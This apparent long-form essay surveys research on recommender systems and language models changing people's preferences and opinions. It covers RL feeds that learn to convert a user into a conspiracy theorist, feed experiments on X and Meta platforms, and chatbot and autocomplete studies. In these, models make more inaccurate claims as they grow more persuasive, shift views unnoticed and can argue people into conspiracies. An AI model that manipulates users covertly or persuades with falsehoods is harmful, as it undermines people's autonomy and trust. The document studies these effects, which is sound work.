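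The first choice in the table matches a recommender that uses reinforcement learning, because each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment. Suppose such a system could turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He scores his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but it converts him, and he scores every later one at +100. The total is −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

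Letting only the original Bob decide would prevent this. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him one, and would pull him back if he began to have doubts. Serving a person's original preferences can also lead him to lose them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition steers him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

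Judging outcomes only by the user's final preferences allows even more influence, because the system then loses nothing by going against what the user wanted earlier. Carroll and colleagues think that training chatbots on people's approval resembles this choice.

Shortening the planning period would protect Bob, but a system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gains a click now but loses the user's trust later. A system that plans further ahead may avoid it, which is partly why YouTube explored longer planning. However, Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases in which a person can move from one state of mind to another but not back. If the changed person yields more reward per step in the long run than the unchanged one ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change her.

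The veto, the paper's own proposal, lets the system influence people only if every self they could become would consider the result at least as good as having no system. A tutor could pass this test if even the reluctant pupil would rather have it than not. The system could not influence Bob at all. That is the right result when a system would draw someone into conspiracy theories, but the veto would also stop a system from helping someone out of them if he would object while he still believed them.

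The same numbers can describe very different influences. Suppose the clips that start at 0.4 are long documentaries, which Denise finds dull at first and comes to love. The far-sighted app still earns 7.5 and the distance from her original tastes is still 3.5, but most people would call this change an education. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to determine the right choice from the mathematics. The documentaries differ from the partisan clips largely in how and why Denise's tastes changed, which none of the eight choices takes into account.

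The model can also represent second-order desires only to a limited extent. Each scoring rule is a way to score what happens from within one state of mind, and none can be used to directly score the move from one state to another. Denise can score clips about getting rich, but she cannot say that she would rather not become a person who enjoys them. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model and suggest that rules for scoring such moves would capture personal autonomy better. This seems the most promising extension, although a system that can change Denise's tastes might also change her views about those changes.

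*Constructive Alignment* (2026) restates the general conclusion that alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences count. But even without a theory of which self to serve, people usually manage to help friends whose preferences change, as the 2024 paper points out.

### Evidence from working systems

Stuart Russell, a co-author of both Carroll papers, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that algorithms designed to maximise clicks already "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". The 2021 blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this but doubts that current ones do. It argues that changing people is hard, and that any gain in predictability would probably be small compared with the noise in the data and the gain from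 showing people what they already like. The post also distinguishes changing what someone wants from introducing her to a channel she then wants to follow.

Companies use reinforcement learning. In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared it with a short-sighted ranking in a test on 40 million Pinterest users. With reinforcement learning, people watched 8.85% more videos, and the number they watched for at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that a longer-term system raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021% in a test on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. These results cannot show whether anyone's tastes changed, because better matching to existing tastes would also raise engagement.

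Pinterest's system also had little opportunity to learn to change people. It gave engagement at each step three-quarters of the weight of the step before, so engagement ten videos later counted less than 6% as much as engagement now. With that discount, the partisan strategy in the ten-clip example would barely win, 2.31 to 2.26. More importantly, the software learned from simulated users whose longer-term interests stayed fixed throughout a session, so it could learn that one video affects the response to the next, but not that months of videos change a person.

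An experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows how hard it is to tell a changed taste from a newly discovered one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a 2022 campaign of videos in which celebrities told people watching between 1 and 5 a.m. to go to sleep. The platform ranked these videos higher for a random tenth of its users until each had received one. In a sample of 200,000 people, the campaign group used the app 14.75% more at night that week than the control group, and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks later, their night-time use was still 3.6% higher.

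Luo and colleagues think the reminders revealed an interest in celebrities that the app had underestimated, and that the app then adjusted its recommendations. Feeds in the campaign group did shift towards categories popular with celebrity fans, such as games, and away from books. However, people also became more likely to watch what the app recommended in almost every category. The researchers attribute this to better recommendations within each category. But they didn't measure anyone's preferences directly, and viewers whose tastes had changed might have behaved in much the same way. The platform's ranking also may not have used reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't test whether software that optimises for long-term reward learns to change people's preferences.

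A company could test whether a far-sighted ranking changes users' preferences by randomly assigning users to a short-sighted or a far-sighted ranking for several months and then giving everyone the same feed. If the far-sighted ranking had only learned more about its users, the two groups would soon make similar choices. If the groups still chose differently, the users would have changed, though some might only have noticed a taste they already had. As of late 2026, no platform appears to have published such a test.

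## What field experiments show about feeds and political views

Researchers can test for changes in political opinions more easily than changes in tastes, because they can ask about opinions directly and can sometimes alter a feed without the platform's help. In 2023, X let users choose between "For You", its ranked feed, and "Following", which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this setting to run an experiment, without X's involvement, on 4,965 active users in the United States.

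### Switching X's ranking on and off

Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Among participants who had started on the same feed, they then compared those assigned to stay on it with those assigned to switch.

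The table shows the differences in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each interval is roughly the range of effects that fit the data.

| At the end of the experiment | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Republican issues as a share of policy priorities | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
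| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. When the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current news, switching the ranking on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21), a small effect. Switching it off moved them 0.02 SD in the same direction.

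The intervals for switching on are wide because that comparison includes only 1,206 people. The other comparison includes three times as many, enough to rule out a reversal of 0.12 SD, so sample size alone doesn't explain the asymmetry. Most people kept to their assigned feed. Among those who installed a browser extension that let the researchers see their settings, 89% complied. In the full sample, 85% said they had complied always or most of the time.

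Views of Ukraine's president apparently shifted within seven weeks, but neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other.

The browser extension also recorded what each feed contained. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked one had about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones. It had 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists.

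Gauthier and his co-authors think these new accounts help explain the asymmetry. Someone who follows an activist because of the ranked feed will still see that activist's posts after switching the ranking off. To check this, they looked at the chronological feeds that participants would have seen at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) for people who had switched the ranking on than for people who had never left the chronological feed.

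This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed, and the 3.7-point difference in the table amounts to about ten people. The researchers never switched the ranking on and then off again for the same person, so they did not directly observe a new opinion outlasting the feed that produced it.

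People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react differently. They were slightly older and better educated, and more of them used X for news. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues concede that the groups may differ in ways they did not measure, such as "autonomy or desire for control". If so, the ranking may have most influenced the people who most wanted to control their feeds.

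The rightward direction may be specific to X in 2023. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi thinks the shift may be a by-product of ranking by engagement, which could favour other views in another country. The change seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

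### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known earlier experiments found no such effect. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 US election. Participants spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

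*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Facebook's chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half. These changes could plausibly push attitudes in opposite directions, so an overall effect of zero doesn't necessarily mean that neither change had an effect.

Other experiments in the same project made narrower changes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment that showed 23,377 users about a third less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Eight measures of attitudes, including belief in false claims, did not change. Another experiment hid all reshared posts, and *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes one that removed political advertisements for six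 weeks. Neither detectably changed polarization.

Critics objected to the timing. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of its internal documents, told Stars and Stripes (2023) that by the autumn of 2020 many users had already joined huge groups, whose posts would then fill a chronological feed. Meta had also introduced some of its most aggressive measures against extreme posts before the election. Participants' friends still had ranked feeds, so the algorithm had often already ranked the posts they shared. The later explanation for the asymmetry on X is similar to Haugen's point about groups.

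Meta paid for the research and helped design it. Michael Wagner, whose job was to evaluate the collaboration, concluded that the company had influenced the agenda but the studies were rigorous. The studies' results can be sound even if Meta would have preferred not to fund an experiment that switched the ranking on.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Researchers can also leave the ranking on and change where one kind of post appears. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to do this on X for 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four features counted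 as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

The extension left each participant's feed unchanged for three days, then altered their exposure to hostile posts for a week. In one experiment, it pushed these posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91%. In the other, it added about eleven hostile posts a day that suited the participant's own politics. Each experiment had a control group.

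Participants rated the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak, but together they are more convincing because two separate experiments moved people in opposite directions, as predicted. The hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions after the experiment.

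An effect measured over one week might fade. Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings for longer, up to six months. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees and lowered a broader index of polarization by 0.027 SD. Participants became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own.

Two of the rankings had statistically significant effects individually, one that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and one that added reliable news. Promoting constructive posts alone did not have a significant effect, though its effect did not differ reliably from that of the version that also demoted toxic posts. The extension worked only on computers, so participants who mostly scrolled on their phones saw little of the new rankings. Changing everyone's feed on the platform itself might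 therefore have a larger effect.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a website that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. In three of their four experiments, participants watched a first video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered four others. For some participants, two of these agreed with the video just watched and two disagreed, while for the rest, three agreed and one disagreed.

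The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than with balanced recommendations. But participants' opinions barely moved. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the researchers could reliably have detected a shift of 0.02 to 0.04, and most effects were indistinguishable from zero. In one experiment, conservatives shifted by 0.03, and moderates who started with a conservative video shifted by 0.05.

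The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that YouTube leads people to ever more extreme videos. Participants watched a fixed series of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase had no detectable effect on opinions, although moderates' opinions did depend on whether the series was liberal or conservative.

Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, so these experiments cannot show how months of recommendations affect people. The recommendations also did not draw on participants' viewing histories. The results are good evidence against the claim that an evening of slanted videos radicalises most people, but they do not rule out a slow effect or a strong effect on a few people.

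### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What changed | How long | Main political effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking on | 7 weeks | Opinions 0.12 SD more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking off | 3 months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts down or up | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder towards the other party |
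| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | Up to 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |
| Liu and colleagues | More one-sided recommendations | 23 minutes | Mostly none; at most 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale |

Switching ranking off did not change attitudes on X or on Meta's platforms. Meta's users had already used ranked feeds for years, so the 2020 experiments could not show how those feeds first affected them. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) supports the idea that the accounts people follow influence their views. Researchers rewarded young American adults for following five video creators each, and those who followed progressive-minded creators shifted to the left on policy. Following an account can evidently change opinions in either direction, depending on whose account it is.

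The platforms also differ in how much political content people see. About half of the posts participants saw on X were about politics. On Facebook in 2020, links to political news made up only 3.9% of what American adults saw, though this figure leaves out political posts without links. Reordering a feed that contains little politics is unlikely to change many votes.

The findings also depend on which outcome a study measures. Polarization measures the distance between two camps, so it would not change if everyone moved to the right by the same amount. Piccardi and his co-authors changed posts that expressed hostility to a party, then asked about feelings towards that party. The switch on X changed a much broader mix of content, and it shifted opinions on particular issues but not feelings about parties.

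A week of altered posts changed feelings that three months of chronological feeds did not, so length of exposure explains less than one might expect. The 2020 election season cannot fully explain Meta's results either. Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers, says in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* that effects might differ outside a divisive campaign, but the two re-ranking experiments found effects during the 2024 campaign.

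Some of the disagreement may also be about very small effects. The 2020 experiments estimated effects on affective polarization to within roughly 0.03 SD, so they could easily have missed an effect of 0.027 SD. An effect that small may still matter in a close election, but it would not be a large change in users' politics.

### From a changed opinion to lost autonomy

A change of opinion is not in itself a loss of autonomy. A participant who thought less of Zelensky after seven weeks may have read a good argument, believed a false one, or picked up the general mood. The people who stayed on the chronological feed are not a neutral baseline, because their opinions also depended on whom they had followed and who posted most often. The experiment shows that the two feeds led to different opinions, but not that either set of opinions was less authentic.

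One defence of the ranked feed is that nobody forced participants to follow anyone. A person who reads several posts by an activist and decides to see more has made a choice, much as she might after reading a magazine a friend lent her. If she would make the same choice knowing how she came across his posts, it is hard to see what she has lost.

But she chose from posts that the ranking had selected. Suppose Denise follows three campaigners against the lorry charge, each because of a post that seemed sensible. The ranking never shows her the council's traffic figures, because few people react to them. She decided to follow each campaigner, but her list is one-sided mostly because of the ranking, and she never had the chance to accept or reject that bias. Switching to the chronological feed won't restore the balance, since it will consist largely of the campaigners' posts. To do that, she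 would have to go through the accounts she follows and remember why she added them.

People may not notice that their feed has been re-ranked. In the experiment on hostile posts, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed no impact on their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that users could not detect the re-ranking. This looks like manipulation if the test is whether the influence is hidden. However, a reader who doesn't notice the change can still understand her own reasons. She can know exactly which post made her angry at the other party without knowing why it was near the top.

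The objection to concealment applies equally to feeds that make people friendlier. Stray's participants had agreed to be in a study but did not know which ranking they had. If a platform adopted one of these rankings for everybody, most users would not even know that their feed might have been altered. Anyone who thinks hostile posts undermine autonomy when their influence goes unnoticed must either say the same about friendly posts or find a relevant difference.

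The six-month trial offers little support for the idea that hostile posts give people a false picture of their opponents and the new rankings correct it. Although one ranking added reliable news, the trial found no effect on people's knowledge of the news or on how much they thought partisans supported political violence. People came to like their opponents slightly more without measurably learning more about them. That may be good for democracy, but it does not clearly make people more self-governing.

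### What an experiment would have to measure

Researchers can't identify the participants whose minds the feed changed, so they can't ask them about it. The survey on X asked about Zelensky and policy priorities only at the end, so nobody knows which participants changed their views. Asking beforehand as well would help, but people also change their minds because of the news, and participants can't tell what they would have thought with the other feed.

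A second random assignment would get around this problem. The experiment would run as follows:

1. Participants state their opinions and say what kinds of influence they would accept, for example whether a feed may choose political posts by how strongly people react to them.
2. The researchers randomly assign them to a ranked or a chronological feed for several weeks.
3. A random half of each group then sees its earlier answers, the posts that its feed favoured and left out, and the accounts it followed along the way. The other half waits equally long without an explanation.
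4. Everyone answers the original questions again. Participants also say whether they endorse how they came to their opinions, and the researchers record which accounts they keep.

On X, about 41% of those who switched the ranking on expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment at the end, compared with 33% of those who did not. If the gap were as wide among people who had received the explanation of how the feed worked, they would have kept their new opinions after reflection, which is decent evidence that the opinions were authentic. If the gap closed only among those people, the shift had depended on their not knowing how the feed worked. If the ranked group's share fell well below 33%, the explanation itself might be pushing people the other way, perhaps because they resented being influenced and overcorrected.

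The answers from the first step are useful because the feed may also have changed the standards by which people judge it. Earlier objections aren't conclusive on their own, but a participant who rejected this kind of influence beforehand and still rejects it after the explanation has a strong complaint.

Judging by the margin of error in the X experiment, such an experiment would need about 5,400 people who begin on the chronological feed to have an 80% chance of detecting that the gap had closed completely. Detecting that it had halved would take about four times as many. Only a quarter of the participants in the X experiment began on that feed, so even the smaller version would require recruiting more than 20,000 users. A platform could easily recruit that many, but independent researchers would struggle to. None of the experiments described here asked participants to judge how their own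 opinions had changed.

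## Persuasion by chatbots and writing assistants

A feed can only choose among things that other people have posted, but a chatbot can write a new argument for Denise and answer her objections. If she decides to write to the council about the lorry charge, an assistant in her word processor can finish her sentences. She can see that the chatbot is arguing for a position, but she may not notice when the assistant does so, because its suggestions appear as the next few words of her own letter. Evidence about persuasion by chatbots is therefore a poor guide to persuasion by writing assistants, and vice versa.

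Both are easier to study than feeds, because researchers can decide which side the software takes and then assign people to it at random.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on British adults recruited online. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for the statement, and then rated it again. A control group had no such conversation. The statements covered 707 issues and included both left-wing and right-wing positions. Participants had to exchange only two rounds of messages to get paid, but the average conversation lasted seven rounds and nine minutes. The experiments included more than 91,000 of these conversations.

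On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the position the model argued for. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

| What the researchers varied | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
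| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Model size mattered less than post-training, the refinement of a model after its initial training. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o, so a campaign or a fraudster would not need a leading laboratory's best model.

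Personalisation had surprisingly little effect, given how much people worry about it. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones, though unlike Hackenburg's team they found no clear benefit from interaction either. But the models in the British experiments were given at most a person's starting opinion, her explanation of it and nine facts such as her age and party. A company with years of Denise's viewing history might persuade her more effectively. And any chatbot that responds to what she has just said is adapting to her, even if it has no stored information about her.

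### Why accuracy fell as persuasion rose

Instructing the model to use facts made it more persuasive because it then made more factual claims. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under this instruction, compared with fewer than 10 under others. Across the eight strategies tested, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Techniques from political psychology, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be persuasive.

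The researchers had a web-searching model grade the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its grades closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the share fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o when it was told to use facts. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. Chatbots with that combination made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That works out at six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

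The experiments suggest that lies do not persuade better than the truth. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate and it was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also had no extra effect once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

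If so, the falsehoods are a by-product of volume, and developers could reduce them without making the chatbot less convincing. One result supports this. Training open models to imitate earlier persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by about 5 percentage points without changing how persuasive the models were. But a campaign that cares only about winning has no reason to make its chatbot more accurate.

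### Voters in three elections

Presidential candidates are a harder test of persuasion than survey policy statements, on which many people have no firm view. About two months before the 2024 election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, assigned more than 2,300 Americans to chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters less, by 1.5 points according to Waldron and 2.3 according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. In Canada and Poland in 2025, similar chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

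Canadians who talked to a chatbot arguing for Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who talked to one arguing for his rival. This gap reflects the influence of both chatbots. Compared with what people had said before the conversation, the pro-Carney chatbot raised his support by 5 points.

Most of the persuasive effect again came from facts. When the researchers stopped the model from using them, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, as Science in Poland reports. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting their opponents. Lin and colleagues found the same difference between the Harris and Trump sides in the opening replies of 12 other models, so it isn't limited to one company's product.

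In the American experiment, about a third of the shift in candidate preference seemed to remain more than a month later. This estimate comes from relating each person's later change of view to their immediate change. A direct comparison of the randomly assigned groups gave effects of a similar size, but most were statistically indistinguishable from zero. A lasting effect is therefore plausible but not established.

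### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

People have always tried to persuade each other, so a chatbot's effect is hard to judge without comparing it with a person's. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Participants typed messages to a partner for a median of 14 minutes without being told whether the partner was a person.

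| Human persuaders | Their effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters lost to the AI, even after coaching. All 56 had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

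The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from writing faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did as well as the coached debaters. The experiment also slowed the debaters slightly, since they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for an answer. A political organiser with prepared replies might close some of the gap.

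In a further test, the AI and canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The sums were tiny, but a donation is stronger evidence of persuasion than a change in a rating.

The effects had mostly faded when 2,782 participants rated the same statements again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so most of the change probably disappears within a year. Nobody yet knows whether these effects would fade or accumulate in someone who talks to a chatbot every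 week.

### From a paid chat to ordinary use

All of these people were in paid studies. Outside a study, they could close the chat after the first paragraph, and most voters would never open it. Participants in Lin's experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), Vargiu and Nai add that real campaigns expose people to competing messages. They put the effect of ordinary political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. The chatbots had larger effects in the experiments, but a fair comparison also depends on how many people each would reach.

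A less persuasive message can easily change more votes than a more persuasive one if it reaches more people. In a made-up example, 5% of voters talk to a chatbot, and it changes the votes of 3% of them, which is 0.15% of all votes. An advertisement reaches 60% of voters and changes the votes of only 0.5% of them, but that is 0.3% of all votes, twice as many.

Ordinary use also differs in that most chatbots have no instructions to persuade anyone. Hundreds of millions of people talk to them every week, sometimes about politics. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues reported in 2026 that conversations with AI increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. When Denise asks her own chatbot about the lorry charge, she may be doing something closer to looking it up than to talking with a canvasser. The more likely problem is that the chatbot agrees with whatever she already suspects.

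### When the assistant supplies the words

Writing assistants don't have the same problem of reach, because they are built into programs that people already use for letters and email. In an early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favored one side, though, as noted earlier, few noticed the slant. These writers were twice as likely to agree with the assistant in their writing as people who wrote without help, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had shifted in the same direction.

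Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". This is roughly what one would expect, because a person halfway through writing a sentence is mostly trying to finish it rather than looking for flaws, as they could when reading an argument.

A larger pair of experiments with 2,582 people found the same result on more serious subjects, including the death penalty, standardised tests in schools and voting by felons. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in March 2026) reports that attitudes moved towards the AI's position and that most participants were unaware of it. A Particle.news summary, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study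 Finds*, gives the shift as roughly 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5. That is an eighth of the scale, about as far as the best chatbots moved people in conversation, though the topics and comparison groups differ too much to rank the two.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift in their opinions. The suggestions also changed opinions more than giving people the same kind of arguments to read. Particle.news reports that opinions shifted even when people did not accept the suggested text, so the usual explanation, that people come to believe what they have written themselves, can't fully account for the effect.

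In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) showed 19 people replays of their own writing sessions and asked what they had been thinking, then analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. The assistant typically made its suggestion after a two-second pause, when many writers were still working out what to say. They then switched from looking for ideas to judging the suggested one. Topics in the suggestions tended to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Some of those topics may have come from the writer, since the assistant continues from the existing text. Still, the writers felt in full control because they could change anything they liked.

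They controlled the text, but had much less control over what came to mind. Suppose Denise is writing about the charge and pauses after "I am concerned that". If the assistant offers "local firms will close", she may delete it and write that local firms will struggle, which changes the wording but keeps the subject. She may never get round to the air outside the primary school. Even if she is warned that the assistant tends to argue against the charge, she won't know what she would have thought of without it.

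Disclosure did little in a commercial setting either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested a shopping chatbot that promoted certain products. When people saw a "Sponsored" label and were told that the chatbot would promote some items, 55.5% chose a sponsored product, compared with about 61% without the label and briefing, a difference that was not statistically significant. The share fell to 40.7% when the chatbot was instructed to hide its persuasive intent, so the version that was most manipulative by the hidden-influence test was also the least effective.

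The researchers deliberately slanted the assistants used in the writing experiments, and most commercial assistants are presumably less slanted. But any assistant must suggest some ideas over others, so all of them change the writer's ideas at least slightly.

### Sounding like someone else

An assistant may also change how readers perceive a writer, even if her opinion stays the same. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 2,939 people to write political paragraphs with and without AI help, and asked 11,091 others to judge the writers without knowing who had used AI. Writers seemed more opinionated, competent, positive and socially privileged when they used AI.

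The writers objected to many of these distortions in how the text portrayed them, yet they preferred the AI-assisted text even when they knew about the distortions. When the researchers trained models to avoid the objectionable distortions, writers were less willing to accept the text.

This can give someone who writes badly more agency. A council may ignore a clumsy letter from a bookkeeper like Denise but answer a fluent one, and further tests found that readers trusted AI-assisted writers more. But the assistant also makes Denise sound surer than she is. If she had doubts about the charge, the assistant removed part of her view when it left them out.

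Sameness of style is a smaller worry. Bhat and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI suggestions led to more predictable language, shorter sentences and more stock phrases. But people have copied condolence letters from books for centuries and meant what they wrote. Stock phrases threaten authorship when writers adopt ready-made opinions along with them. The experiments on slanted suggestions are better evidence of that than counts of clichés.

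### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best argument for AI persuasion is that it can correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found none false.

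Many people who held such beliefs seem never to have met anyone with the patience or knowledge to answer their particular points. Many psychologists had thought that these beliefs met emotional needs and that facts could not change them. A later study, which Waldron describes, found that the arguments also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so participants were probably not just deferring to a machine.

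On most accounts of autonomy, these people gained it. They acquired more accurate beliefs to act on by considering answers to their own evidence. If someone explained the procedure to them afterwards, few would have much reason to feel alienated from how their beliefs changed. The conversation was also less one-sided than it looks, because the believer had already argued the other side.

But the method also works when the conclusion is false, as Costello and colleagues showed in their 2026 paper *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*.

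### Does giving reasons respect autonomy?

Philosophers usually treat rational persuasion as respectful influence, and AI persuasion seems to be largely rational. Chatbots persuade mainly with facts and lose most of their persuasive effect without them, while psychological tricks are less effective. One could conclude that a person who changes her mind after such a conversation has exercised her autonomy.

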